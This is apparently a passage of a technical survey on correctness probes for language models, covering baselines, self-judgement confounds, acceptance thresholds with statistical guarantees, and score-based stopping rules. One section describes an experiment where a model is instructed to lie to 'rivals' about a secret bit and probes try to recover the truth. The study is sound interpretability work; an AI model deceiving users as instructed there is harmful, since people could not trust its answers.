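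For the within-question test, the evaluator samples several answers to each question, keeps the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, computes an AUROC for each question, and averages them. Few questions qualify when the model is strong, so the confidence interval around the average can be wide. The evaluator should compute that interval by resampling whole questions, because answers to the same question are not independent.

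### A looped language model

Kirin applied most of this procedure to Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The model was given synthetic logic problems, in which it reads facts and rules and decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown. A linear probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, only in responses that had not stated an answer by then.

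On the first 599 questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and added six facts about each one to the token-confidence baseline, including the depth of proof the question needed. This baseline reached 0.681, and the hidden states alone reached 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The baseline was demanding because the six facts included which option was correct, which nobody would know in actual use.

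The probe distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question better than this small gain suggests. It scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Question difficulty can't explain this result, because it is the same for both answers in a pair.

But a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens got 75%, which means much of the signal was visible in the text. The probe's accuracy also varied with timing. The wrong answer came earlier than the right one in 78% of all 237 pairs, and the probe picked the right answer in 76% of those pairs and 52% of the others. Kirin found this after seeing the main result, and suggests that the model may have been hurrying toward a wrong answer. A within-question test controls for question difficulty, but two answers to the same question can still differ in length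 and timing, so the test also needs the baselines.

The result did not clearly hold elsewhere either. The probe got 53% of same-question pairs right on grade-school arithmetic and 57% on a related version of the model, and both intervals included chance.

### Long answers

Length can predict errors for reasons that have little to do with mistakes in reasoning. In an earlier arithmetic test, Kirin limited the model to 224 new tokens, and 61% of answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that the grading program could parse were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong at 224 tokens had been cut off at the limit, so a head trained on those labels could do well by predicting which answers would be long.

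Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with text and length baselines on a much larger scale. They collected 144,000 reasoning traces on hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A probe trained on whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's lead was statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05 they had required in advance. After they removed the influence of length, difficulty and three other variables, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72.

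The probe was also well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.014 for the smaller model and 0.024 for the larger. But at a threshold of 0.5, it would have accepted about 78% of the larger model's wrong answers. Only about 17% of that model's answers were wrong, so the probe could accept most of the wrong ones and still be well calibrated on average.

The researchers also tested whether probes could find the step at which a solution failed. They restarted the model from many points in each wrong trace and recorded how often it still reached the right answer. They defined the failing step as the first one from which the success rate stayed at or below 10%. Their baseline always guessed a point a fixed fraction of the way through the trace.

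One comparison tested how well the length rule and two probes located the failing step in 818 wrong traces from the smaller model. The "value" probe was trained to predict the success rate at each step, and the "final-label" probe was trained to predict only whether the final answer was right. Each probe was run with five random seeds on each of two sets of inputs, and the length rule did better in all 20 runs. It came within two steps of the failing step in 45% of traces, compared with 32% to 38% for the probes, even though the value probe had been trained on many of these traces.

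A probe trained directly on the failing step came closer to the length rule, with 46.3% against 46.9% on a different set of traces. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two versions. The states may therefore contain some information about the error's location, and the researchers suspect that noisy labels hid it. Locating the error is a different task from predicting correctness, but these results mean that a sudden drop in a score during reasoning is weak evidence that the error is at that step.

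### The model's own opinion

Suppose a model computes 14 × 14 as 197 and outputs "Yes" when asked whether that is correct. A head that detects errors should give the answer a low score, but a head that has learned to predict the model's "Yes" or "No" should give it a high one. The model's "Yes" or "No" usually matches whether the answer is correct, so ordinary test data can't distinguish the two heads.

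In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four language models with up to 14 billion parameters answer questions about mathematics and film actors, then judge their own answers. Lu collected cases where a model misjudged whether its answer was correct.

| | Model accepts its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Both signals high | Conflict |
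| Wrong answer | Conflict | Both signals low |

Lu built a simple probe from the average difference between the model's internal states for right and wrong answers, without using the model's judgements. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, so the probe could not rely on question difficulty. Lu trained the probe on one subject and tested it on conflict cases from the other, where the model had accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the probe tended to rank the accepted wrong answers above the rejected right ones, with a probability between 57% and 87%.

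Lu also separated the part of the signal associated with correctness from the part associated with self-judgement. Even on new questions from the same subject, the correctness part ranked conflict cases better than chance in only one of eight tests. However, Lu kept only confident judgements on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so the study does not measure how common such conflicts are in use. Lu tested only linear directions, and a head trained for the task might do better.

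*Auditing the Judge* (2026) has evidence in the other direction. It used competition mathematics to compare probes with a judge model's probability of replying "YES". The probe had the higher AUROC in all 15 combinations of three models and five difficulty levels, by 0.02 to 0.19. The probes therefore seem to capture more than the stated verdict. But a higher AUROC over all answers does not show whether a probe follows correctness or the model's opinion when the two conflict.

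Asking the model directly is also worth the extra computation only if it predicts correctness better than signals that take less computation. Phalod compared P(True) with two likelihood scores that come from answering a multiple-choice question. One adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option, and the other divides that total by the number of tokens. The table gives the AUROC of each.

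| Model | ARC: average likelihood | ARC: total likelihood | ARC: P(True) | TruthfulQA: average likelihood | TruthfulQA: total likelihood | TruthfulQA: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
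| DeepSeek distilled | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

P(True) beat both likelihood scores for three models on ARC-Challenge, but not for any model on TruthfulQA. Those three models answered 49% to 60% of the ARC questions correctly, while the other two got about 28%, little better than guessing among four options. Self-checking seems to add information when the model has some ability at the task and the questions do not target common misconceptions. Rewording the prompt also made a difference, raising Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

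For Qwen-7B on ARC, the system could answer 46% of questions at a 10% error rate using P(True), compared with 33% using total likelihood and 1% using average likelihood. The results for P(True) and total likelihood are not fully comparable, because total likelihood was also used to select the answers it scored, while P(True) scored answers selected by average likelihood. P(True) scored only one answer per question, so the study can't show whether it would help choose between answers to the same question.

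### When two labels never disagree

A probe can't learn the difference between two labels that agree on every training example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a small game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell allies the true bit and rivals the opposite. With allies, the true bit is always the answer the model was told to give, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could learn either label.

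With rivals, the two labels are always opposite. When a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters lied to every rival, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, which is an almost perfectly reversed ranking. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the true bit from the same internal states with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's result doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

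An ordinary validation test does not catch the problem. In an experiment with a Llama model, two probes classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Some of Jayabahu's ally-trained probes did follow the truth despite the aliasing, but the training data can't guarantee that a probe will.

The experiment is limited because the probe trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have recovered a copy of the input. In addition, these probes decoded a fact, whereas a correctness head scores an answer. A correctness head can still have the same ambiguity if its training questions always ask for the correct answer. For example, a company might later instruct the model to tell customers that a product is in stock when it isn't. A head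 that learned to predict whether an answer is the one the prompt asks for would then give the false answer a high score. To test for this, the evaluator needs cases where the instructions call for a wrong answer and the label still marks that answer as wrong.

### What to report

A report on a correctness head should contain:

- the exact label, how the grader assigned it, and what happened to answers that hit the token limit
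- confirmation that training, the choice of layer and final testing used separate questions
- the numbers of questions, right answers, wrong answers and mixed questions, with intervals based on resampling questions
- AUROC across and within questions, for the head and for each baseline (length, token confidence, difficulty and visible text)
- the gain from adding the head to all the baselines together
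- calibration error, and the share of wrong answers accepted at the threshold in use
- results on answers where correctness conflicts with the model's own judgement, and on answers where it conflicts with the instructions
- the tasks, models and settings covered by the test, since results may not transfer to others

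## Setting an acceptance threshold with an error guarantee

A head that passes these tests still needs an acceptance threshold. The operator can calculate one from how harmful errors and deferrals are, or search labelled data for a threshold that lets few enough errors through. With enough labelled cases, the search can also provide a statistical guarantee.

### Calculating the threshold from costs

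Suppose a wrong answer costs 20 units if the system releases it, passing the case to a person costs 1, and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, releasing it costs 20 × (1 − p) on average. This is less than 1 when p is above 0.95. At exactly 0.95 the two costs are equal, so the system can accept at 0.95 or more. In general:

threshold = 1 − (cost of a deferral / cost of an error)

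Chow's rule, which goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, accepts an answer when its expected error cost is lower than the cost of deferring to a reviewer. This minimizes the average cost if the probabilities are correct. The cost of a deferral should include the reviewer's mistakes. If a wrong answer costs 20 units, the reviewer's time costs 1 unit, and the reviewer gets 2% of cases wrong, a deferral costs 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4 units and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.93.

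The rule only needs each estimated probability to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, as Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2021). *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

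### The risk-coverage curve

In an invented system, the head outputs the exact chance that each answer is wrong. Out of 100 answers, 50 have a 1% chance of being wrong, 20 have a 4% chance, 20 have a 10% chance and 10 have a 50% chance. The costs are the same as before.

| Accept answers with an error probability up to | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1.0% | 60 |
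| 4% | 70% | 1.9% | 56 |
| 10% | 90% | 3.7% | 76 |
| 50% | 100% | 8.3% | 166 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Chow's rule accepts answers with an error probability of up to 5%, which corresponds to the second row, the one with the lowest loss.

Operators who can't assign a numerical penalty to an error can instead set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize that risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that the same kind of rule is optimal for both of these problems and for Chow's, with a cutoff that depends on the problem. The rule accepts every answer whose error probability is below the cutoff, rejects every answer above it, and may accept a random share of those exactly at it.

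The cutoff for a target risk can be surprisingly loose. With a maximum selective risk of 5%, the best rule for the invented system accepts all of the first three groups and about 27% of the last, even though each answer in the last group has a 50% chance of being wrong. The rule can accept these answers because the many safe ones keep the average risk low enough. A selective risk of 5% is therefore a much weaker guarantee than a 5% limit on each answer's error probability.

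The same proof implies that any score that ranks answers by their probability of error is enough to build the optimal rule, because a search on labelled data can find the right cutoff on that score's scale. A threshold calculated from the penalties for errors and deferrals, however, requires calibrated scores. In the earlier batch of ten answers, Method C's scores ranked the answers well but were not calibrated. If the penalty for an error is five times the penalty for a deferral, Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.8, at which the system releases all four of Method C's errors.

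Calibration alone can't fix ranking errors, as method B showed and as Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*.

### When zero errors are possible

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, proved that a system can sometimes avoid all errors by abstaining. They studied two-class classification under strong assumptions: the labels contain no noise, the training examples come independently from the population the system will face, and the true rule is one of a known set of candidates.

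One strategy keeps every candidate rule that fits all the training examples, and answers only when they all agree. The true rule is always among them, so a unanimous answer can't be wrong. Provably, no other strategy that guarantees zero error has larger coverage.

If the set of candidate rules is finite, the coverage has a guaranteed minimum. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at least

1 − (|F| × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

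where |F| is the number of candidate rules and m is the number of training examples. With 1,000 rules and δ = 0.05, this gives at least 93% coverage from 10,000 examples, but only 30% from 1,000 examples.

With infinitely many rules, the guaranteed minimum coverage can be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a case with linear classifiers in which the strategy rejects everything, however many training examples it has. For some data distributions, such as mixtures of Gaussians, they could still guarantee useful coverage.

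None of this transfers directly to a correctness head. A neural network's weights can take so many values that the finite bound is useless, and real labels contain noise. The optimal strategy also checks whether rules agree, whereas a correctness head compares a single score with a threshold. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) later dropped the assumption of noise-free labels. In that setting, a system that abstains can match the best rule in the set on the cases it accepts, but that rule can itself make errors. For a correctness head, the realistic goal is a low error rate at a stated level of confidence.

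### Finding the threshold on labelled data

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a procedure for this that works with any trained classifier and any score:

1. Choose the highest acceptable selective risk, r, and the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails, δ.
2. Collect m labelled cases, drawn independently from the population the system will serve and not used in training. Sort them by score.
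3. Try the score in the middle of the list as the threshold. Count the accepted cases, n, and the errors among them, e.
4. Calculate an upper bound b on the selective risk. This is the error rate at which the chance of seeing e or fewer errors in n cases is only δ/k, where k is the number of thresholds the search will try, about log₂ m.
5. If b is below r, lower the threshold so that the system accepts more. Otherwise raise it. Repeat until the search has tried k thresholds, halving the remaining range each time.
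6. Among the thresholds whose bound is below r, use the one with the largest coverage.

The division by k is a Bonferroni correction. Each bound fails with probability at most δ/k, so the probability that any of the k bounds fails is at most δ. Without the correction, the search would tend to select thresholds that looked safe by luck.

The published pseudocode returns the last threshold it tried, together with its bound, even if that bound is above r. The proof sketch also treats each threshold as fixed, although the search uses the labels to choose the next one. An operator can avoid this second problem by choosing a list of thresholds in advance and dividing δ by the length of the list.

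Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using about 5,000 images for the search, 5,000 for testing and δ = 0.001. With a target error rate of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong, compared with about 6.5% for the network on all images. This met the target, but the guarantee looks weaker than stated. On the search images, the system accepted about 3,900 and got about 31 of them wrong. The formula in step 4 gives a bound of about 1.5% for those counts, while the paper lists 0.99%.

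### How many labelled cases it takes

The bound is easiest to calculate when a single threshold is set in advance and none of the accepted cases are errors. If the true error rate is b, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted cases is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives b ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence therefore takes about 300 accepted, labelled cases with no errors.

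Each error raises the bound:

| Errors among accepted cases | Upper bound with 300 accepted cases | Accepted cases needed to certify 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1,049 |

Only accepted cases count toward these numbers. If the system accepts half of all cases, the operator has to label about 600 to get 300 accepted ones.

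A system that meets the target can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the target, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 cases. With 1,049 cases and up to five errors allowed, its chance of passing rises to about 57%. The operator has to choose the sample size beforehand, because adding cases until the test passes makes it more likely that a system passes by luck.

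Trying more thresholds also raises the number of accepted cases needed, though slowly. If none of the accepted cases is an error, certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes 299 of them for one threshold, 597 for the best of 20 and 779 for the best of 125. Tightening the target to 0.1% raises the number much more, to about 3,000 for one threshold, which is a serious obstacle when the errors that matter are rare and severe.

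### Paying for the choice of threshold

When there are few labelled cases, it can be better to choose the threshold on one set and test only that threshold on another. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared this with a Bonferroni correction in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*. They translated a model's answers to mathematics problems into statements for Lean, a proof checker, and accepted an answer only if three measures based on Lean's results were high enough. They had 125 combinations of cutoffs, 151 calibration problems and a target risk of 15%.

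With the correction for 125 combinations, no rule could be certified in any of 20 random partitions of the data. When the rule was chosen on separate development data and tested once, it could be certified in 12 of the 20. The chosen rules accepted only about 32 of 151 problems (21%). Even with no errors, 32 accepted cases give an upper bound on the error rate of 9% for a single test and 22% after the correction. Improving the signal with a better translator into Lean helped more than changing the statistics. A rule could then be certified in 17 of 20 partitions despite the correction, and it accepted about 48% of problems.

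In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare corrected and uncorrected tests of 23 preset acceptance rules, using 2,326 answers to competition mathematics problems, 99 of them wrong. Most of the rules check whether new attempts at the problem reach the same answer. At an error target of 0.5%, uncorrected tests certified a rule in all 15 splits of the data, but the chosen rules exceeded the target on test data. Corrected tests certified a rule in only 5 splits, and none exceeded the target. At a looser target of 1.5%, corrected tests certified a rule in all 15 splits. Coverage averaged 76%, and no rule exceeded the target on test data.

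The model's own P(True) ranked answers better than chance, but Lee and colleagues could not certify a threshold on it in any of the 15 splits, even at a target error rate of 2%. The cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones accepted 72.5% of the right answers and 54.5% of the wrong ones. Since 4.3% of all answers were wrong, about 3.2% of the accepted answers would still be wrong. Accepting only answers that agreed with one new attempt by an 8-billion-parameter model would leave about 0.5% wrong, because the attempt agreed with 80.2% of right answers and 9.0% of wrong ones. That attempt took about 5,400 generated tokens, while P(True) took none. With a correctness classifier trained on the calibration labels, which did a little better than P(True), they could certify a threshold in 3 splits.

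### Newer methods for language models

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply the same kind of confidence bound to question answering. Their method, confidence-interval calibration, guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns either no threshold or one whose selective risk is within the target. The theorem requires a preset list of thresholds and a correction for the list's length. The algorithm they ran instead tries every score in the calibration data as a threshold, without a correction. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds in a preset order, each at the full δ. But fixed-sequence testing has to stop at the first threshold that fails, and their algorithm continues, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

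Their experiments also show that the results depend heavily on the model. They scored answers by how much the meaning varied across ten samples, and repeated the calibration on 100 random splits of a set of common-sense questions. With a 5% target error rate and exact binomial bounds, the calibration found a threshold for Qwen2.5-14B in every split, and the model answered 66% of test questions with an error rate of 4.4%. It never found one for Vicuna-7B, which got 41% of all questions wrong. It found one for Vicuna-13B in only 14 splits, and the average test error in those was 5.5%, above the target.

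A valid guarantee limits how often calibration returns a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target, but it would not rule out a result like the last one. With δ = 0.05, calibration can return such a threshold in up to 5 out of 100 runs on average, even if only 14 runs return any threshold. An operator who tries many weak models and keeps whichever passes can therefore end up with an unsafe threshold far more than 5% of the time.

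Group-conditional control is meant to prevent low error rates on easy questions from masking high error rates on hard ones. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that with a single threshold, risk exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of groups. Their method sets a threshold for each group, such as each combination of subject and difficulty, and aims to keep every group within the limit at once. With two of the three models, it had no violations in 500 trials on ARC-Challenge, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that, by the 3/n rule, zero violations in 500 independent trials would still be consistent with a violation rate of 0.6%. These trials were also not independent, because they resampled the same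 data.

The guarantee is also incomplete, because the method corrects for the number of groups but not for the 100 thresholds it tries in each group. Salem and colleagues ran two versions and claim an exact guarantee only for the one that calibrates each level of the hierarchy on separate data. The default version reuses the data to keep coverage higher.

A low selective risk is of little use if the system accepts almost nothing. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, bound three quantities together: the selective risk, the share of cases accepted, and the average benefit after subtracting a penalty for abstaining. All three bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, even though the method picks the threshold after seeing the results for a preset list of thresholds. The method needs separate data for training, for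 setting up the list and for certification. Yu and Liu tested it on images. It certified more coverage than a standard method on one image-segmentation dataset and had no advantage on another. Its usefulness for language models is still unknown.

### What a guarantee promises

Suppose 100 teams calibrate the same system, each on its own sample from the same population. Ninety end up with a selective risk of 2% and ten with 30%. If they all have the same coverage, the average risk is 4.8%, which satisfies a guarantee of at most 5% on average over calibration samples, even though ten teams far exceed 5%. A guarantee that the risk is at most 5% with 95% probability would rule this pattern out, because it allows on average no more than five of the 100 teams to exceed 5%. It doesn't limit how high the risk can be for those five.

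Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that even the average guarantee can easily fail. An earlier method, LEC, picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while meeting a risk condition on the calibration data. The paper gives an exact example in which the selective risk at this threshold exceeds the target on average. Selective risk can rise or fall as the threshold is lowered, because each newly accepted answer may be right or wrong, so the chosen threshold may have met the condition only by luck.

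Their own method starts from a threshold with a known safety margin and limits how far the search can move from it. If the operator certifies that margin on separate data, the average guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. The guarantee is still an average over the final calibration samples, so it does not cover the particular threshold one operator gets.

An operator can't rely on a method's name to know what it guarantees. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes conformal risk control as bounding the expected value of a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, while Salem and colleagues describe it as bounding selective risk with high probability. The operator has to read the theorem to see which quantity it bounds, and whether the bound holds on average or with high probability.

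Neither type of guarantee gives the probability that a particular answer is right. In the invented system above, a threshold could meet a 5% target and still release an answer with a 50% chance of being wrong. Finding the probability for a single answer requires a score that is accurate for that kind of case.

### Assumptions

The guarantees depend on conditions that the operator has to check:

- **Exchangeability.** The calibration cases and future cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probabilities. The binomial bounds in this section need more than this, namely independent cases from one fixed population. Dong and Shinnou state their theorem for exchangeable data, but their proof uses independence. New tasks or users can break either condition.
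- **Independent answers.** Several answers to the same problem carry less information than the same number of answers to different problems. Lee and colleagues had up to five answers per problem, and errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.45. Counting each problem once widened all of their risk bounds.
- **Unused labels.** The calibration cases must play no part in training the model, fitting the head or choosing its layer.
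- **A declared search.** The operator has to fix the candidate thresholds in advance and correct for all of them, or choose one on separate data.
- **Correct labels.** The guarantee covers whatever the grader counts as an error. On one dataset, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6, so a fluent wrong answer could count as right.
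- **An unchanged system.** The model, prompt, sampling settings and head must stay as they were during calibration. If the score also decides when computation stops, the calibration answers must come from runs that used the same stopping rule.

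## Stopping computation on the score

The guarantees above cover a single decision about each answer. A stopping rule applies its threshold repeatedly until an answer reaches it, so a model that keeps producing wrong answers gets many chances to have one accepted. The rule also depends on whether more computation would help, which the correctness score doesn't measure.

### The value of another step

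A model should continue computing while the expected gain in correctness is worth more than the computation. For example, if a right answer is worth 100 steps of computation more than a wrong one, another step is worth taking when it raises the probability of a right answer by more than 1 percentage point, whatever the current score.

Looking one step ahead can end a run too early. If the next three steps change nothing and the fourth has a 10% chance of solving the puzzle, none of the first three is worth running by itself, but the four together cost 4 units for an expected gain of 10. So the model should continue if, for any number of further steps k:

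value of a right answer × (expected probability after k steps − current probability) > k × cost of a step

The correctness score estimates only the probability that the current answer is correct, which can be a poor guide to whether more computation would make it correct. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two Tiny Recursive Models on 1,000 hard sudokus. After the usual 16 steps, one model had solved 592 puzzles and the other 744. When both continued to 512 steps with the same weights, the first solved 283 of its 408 remaining puzzles and the second solved 175 of its 256. More than two-thirds of the apparent failures were therefore unfinished computations. A perfect correctness head would have scored all of these puzzles 0 at step 16, and a rule that stopped on low scores would have left them unsolved.

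For the first model, half of the late solutions came by step 62 and three quarters by step 130. This is enough for a rough estimate of what each one cost, if every puzzle stops as soon as the model solves it:

| Steps | Late solutions | Steps run per late solution |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 62 | about 141 | 90 to 130 |
| 63 to 130 | about 71 | 190 to 260 |
| 131 to 512 | about 71 | 670 to 1,050 |

If a solution is worth 500 steps of computation, the model should stop at about step 130. This stopping point is based on averages over all unsolved puzzles, and a score that distinguished the puzzles close to a solution would allow better decisions about when to stop.

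The estimate doesn't carry over to other tasks. *Resample the Answer* (Illouz, 2026) continued failed runs of Tiny Recursive Models for up to 256 more steps. This solved 74% of the failures on Sudoku-Extreme, but only 16% on Pencil Puzzle Bench (PPBench), a collection of several kinds of grid puzzle. Extra steps can also do harm. When Illouz ran every PPBench puzzle for 48 steps instead of 16, the model failed 10 of the 212 puzzles it had solved in 16, and its accuracy fell from 68.8% to 68.2%.

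### Checking more than once

Suppose a wrong answer passes a check 2% of the time, and a model that never finds the right answer goes through 14 checks. If the checks are independent, the chance that a wrong answer passes at least one of them is 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%.

Real checks are correlated, because the same head looks at the same problem each time, and often at the same answer. Here are three invented cases in which a single check has the same 2% error rate:

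| Which wrong answers pass | One check | At least one of 14 checks | Two checks in a row, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every problem: 2% chance at each check | 2% | 25% | 0.5% |
| One problem in ten: 20% chance at each check | 2% | 9.6% | 3.7% |
| One problem in fifty: passes every check | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Correlation between the head's errors lowers the total number of false acceptances but makes them harder to remove. Requiring two acceptances in a row removes nearly all of them when the errors are independent, but removes none when the head is wrong about the same problems every time.

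An operator therefore can't work out how often the stopping rule will fail from the error rate of a single check. To measure that, the operator has to run the complete rule, including every check it would make in use, on labelled problems and record whether the final answer is right. Each problem counts as one case, however many checks it went through. The methods for certifying a threshold then apply to these outcomes. Checking more often or allowing a longer run creates a different rule, which needs its own test.

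### Gated Answer Resampling

Illouz's main contribution, published in October 2026, is a stopping rule called Gated Answer Resampling. It spends extra computation only on puzzles whose first answer the head rejects:

1. Run the Tiny Recursive Model for its usual 16 steps and read the correctness score.
2. If the score is at least 0.5, return the grid and stop.
3. Otherwise, reset both internal states to their starting values. In the answer state, give every cell that the puzzle leaves open a random vector of the same length as the usual starting vector.
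4. Run another 16 steps and check the score again. Repeat from step 3 until a grid is accepted or the retries run out.
5. If the head has accepted nothing, return the grid with the highest score.

The rule needs no further training. Illouz tested it with limits of 16 and 64 retries, and measured computation in ordinary 16-step runs per puzzle, averaged over all puzzles.

| | Sudoku-Extreme | PPBench |
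|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 1,000 | 308 |
| Accuracy, ordinary run | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, up to 16 retries | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| Accuracy, up to 64 retries | 99.4% | 85.6% |
| Cost, up to 16 retries | 1.68 runs | 3.48 runs |
| Cost, up to 64 retries | 2.03 runs | 7.08 runs |

Part of the gain comes from randomizing the answer state rather than the state that holds intermediate work. With 64 retries, randomizing the answer state recovered 54% of the PPBench failures, while randomizing the intermediate state recovered 27%. Illouz attributes the difference to how often the model updates each state. It recomputes the intermediate state 18 times per step, using the current answer each time, so a change to the intermediate state is partly lost. It updates the answer state only three times per step, and a new starting answer affects everything computed from it.

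The rest comes from the head. It accepted the answers to all 859 sudokus and all 212 PPBench puzzles that the ordinary run had solved, so the retries could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Applying the same head in the same way to the noisy sampling of Sghaier and colleagues reduced the number of runs per PPBench puzzle from 300 to 42, and accuracy rose by about 2 points.

The head was less reliable at rejecting wrong answers. On PPBench, it accepted 224 of the 308 first answers, and 12 of those were wrong. Selective risk was 5.4% at 73% coverage, with a 95% upper bound of about 8.5%. On Sudoku-Extreme, it accepted 860 first answers and one was wrong, a selective risk of 0.1% at 86% coverage. The type of head and the threshold don't explain the difference, because they are the same in both models.

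Answers accepted on a retry were much less accurate than accepted first answers. Illouz reports that 20.6% of the 84 re-opened PPBench puzzles still had no accepted answer before the 64th retry, so about 67 had one. But the retries solved only about 52 puzzles, so at least 15 of the 67 accepted answers (about 22%) were wrong. Across first answers and retries, the rule accepted an answer for about 94% of puzzles, and at least 9% of those answers were wrong. An operator who had validated only the first check would have expected 5.4% to be wrong.

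The same figures show that checks on the same puzzle are strongly correlated. The head accepted 12 of the 96 wrong first answers, or 12.5%. If it had accepted a wrong answer on each retry independently with that probability, about 0.02% of puzzles would have gone through 63 retries without an acceptance. About 17 of the 84 puzzles, or 20%, did.

The accuracy figures may be slightly too high, because Illouz used labels from the reported puzzles when choosing what to randomize. Illouz also did not test the rule on Maze-Hard, where Corbett and colleagues found this kind of head unhelpful, or on any other type of model.

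### Stopping a language model's reasoning

The 24% token saving that Zhang and colleagues report comes from one 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, and it depends on the threshold for the probe's score:

| Threshold | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 88.6% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

The 24% saving came with a loss of 0.4 points, or about two questions on a test of this size. At a threshold of 0.80, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% when the model always stopped after a fixed number of provisional answers and used about as many tokens. Zhang and colleagues got these results by trying a range of thresholds on the test questions. An operator has to choose a threshold beforehand and might do a little worse.

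*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compares stopping rules under a limit on the share of questions that the model gets wrong because it stopped early but would have answered correctly with full reasoning. That share depends only on the answers finally returned, so certifying that it stays within the limit tests the whole stopping rule.

The stopping rule LearnStop interrupts the reasoning at set points and makes the model give a short answer. A logistic regression then computes a score from eight features, such as the model's confidence in the answer, how long the answer has stayed the same, and how often the reasoning contains words like "wait". If the score reaches the threshold, the model returns the short answer. Otherwise it discards that answer and continues reasoning.

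The first version of the paper, from July 2026, compared LearnStop with rules based on a single signal, such as confidence. With a limit of 15% on lost answers, the results fell into three regimes:

- **Mathematics with free-form answers.** For two Qwen3 models, LearnStop saved 34% to 51% of tokens, which was 3 to 21 points more than the best single signal. Answers in these runs often switched between right and wrong, so it helped to combine signals.
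- **Multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro).** For the same models, a single signal saved 3 to 4 points more. About half of these questions were already answered correctly at the first interruption, and confidence alone was enough to recognize them.
- **Small, hard benchmarks (AIME and GPQA).** No rule that stopped early could be certified, so the model had to reason to the end.

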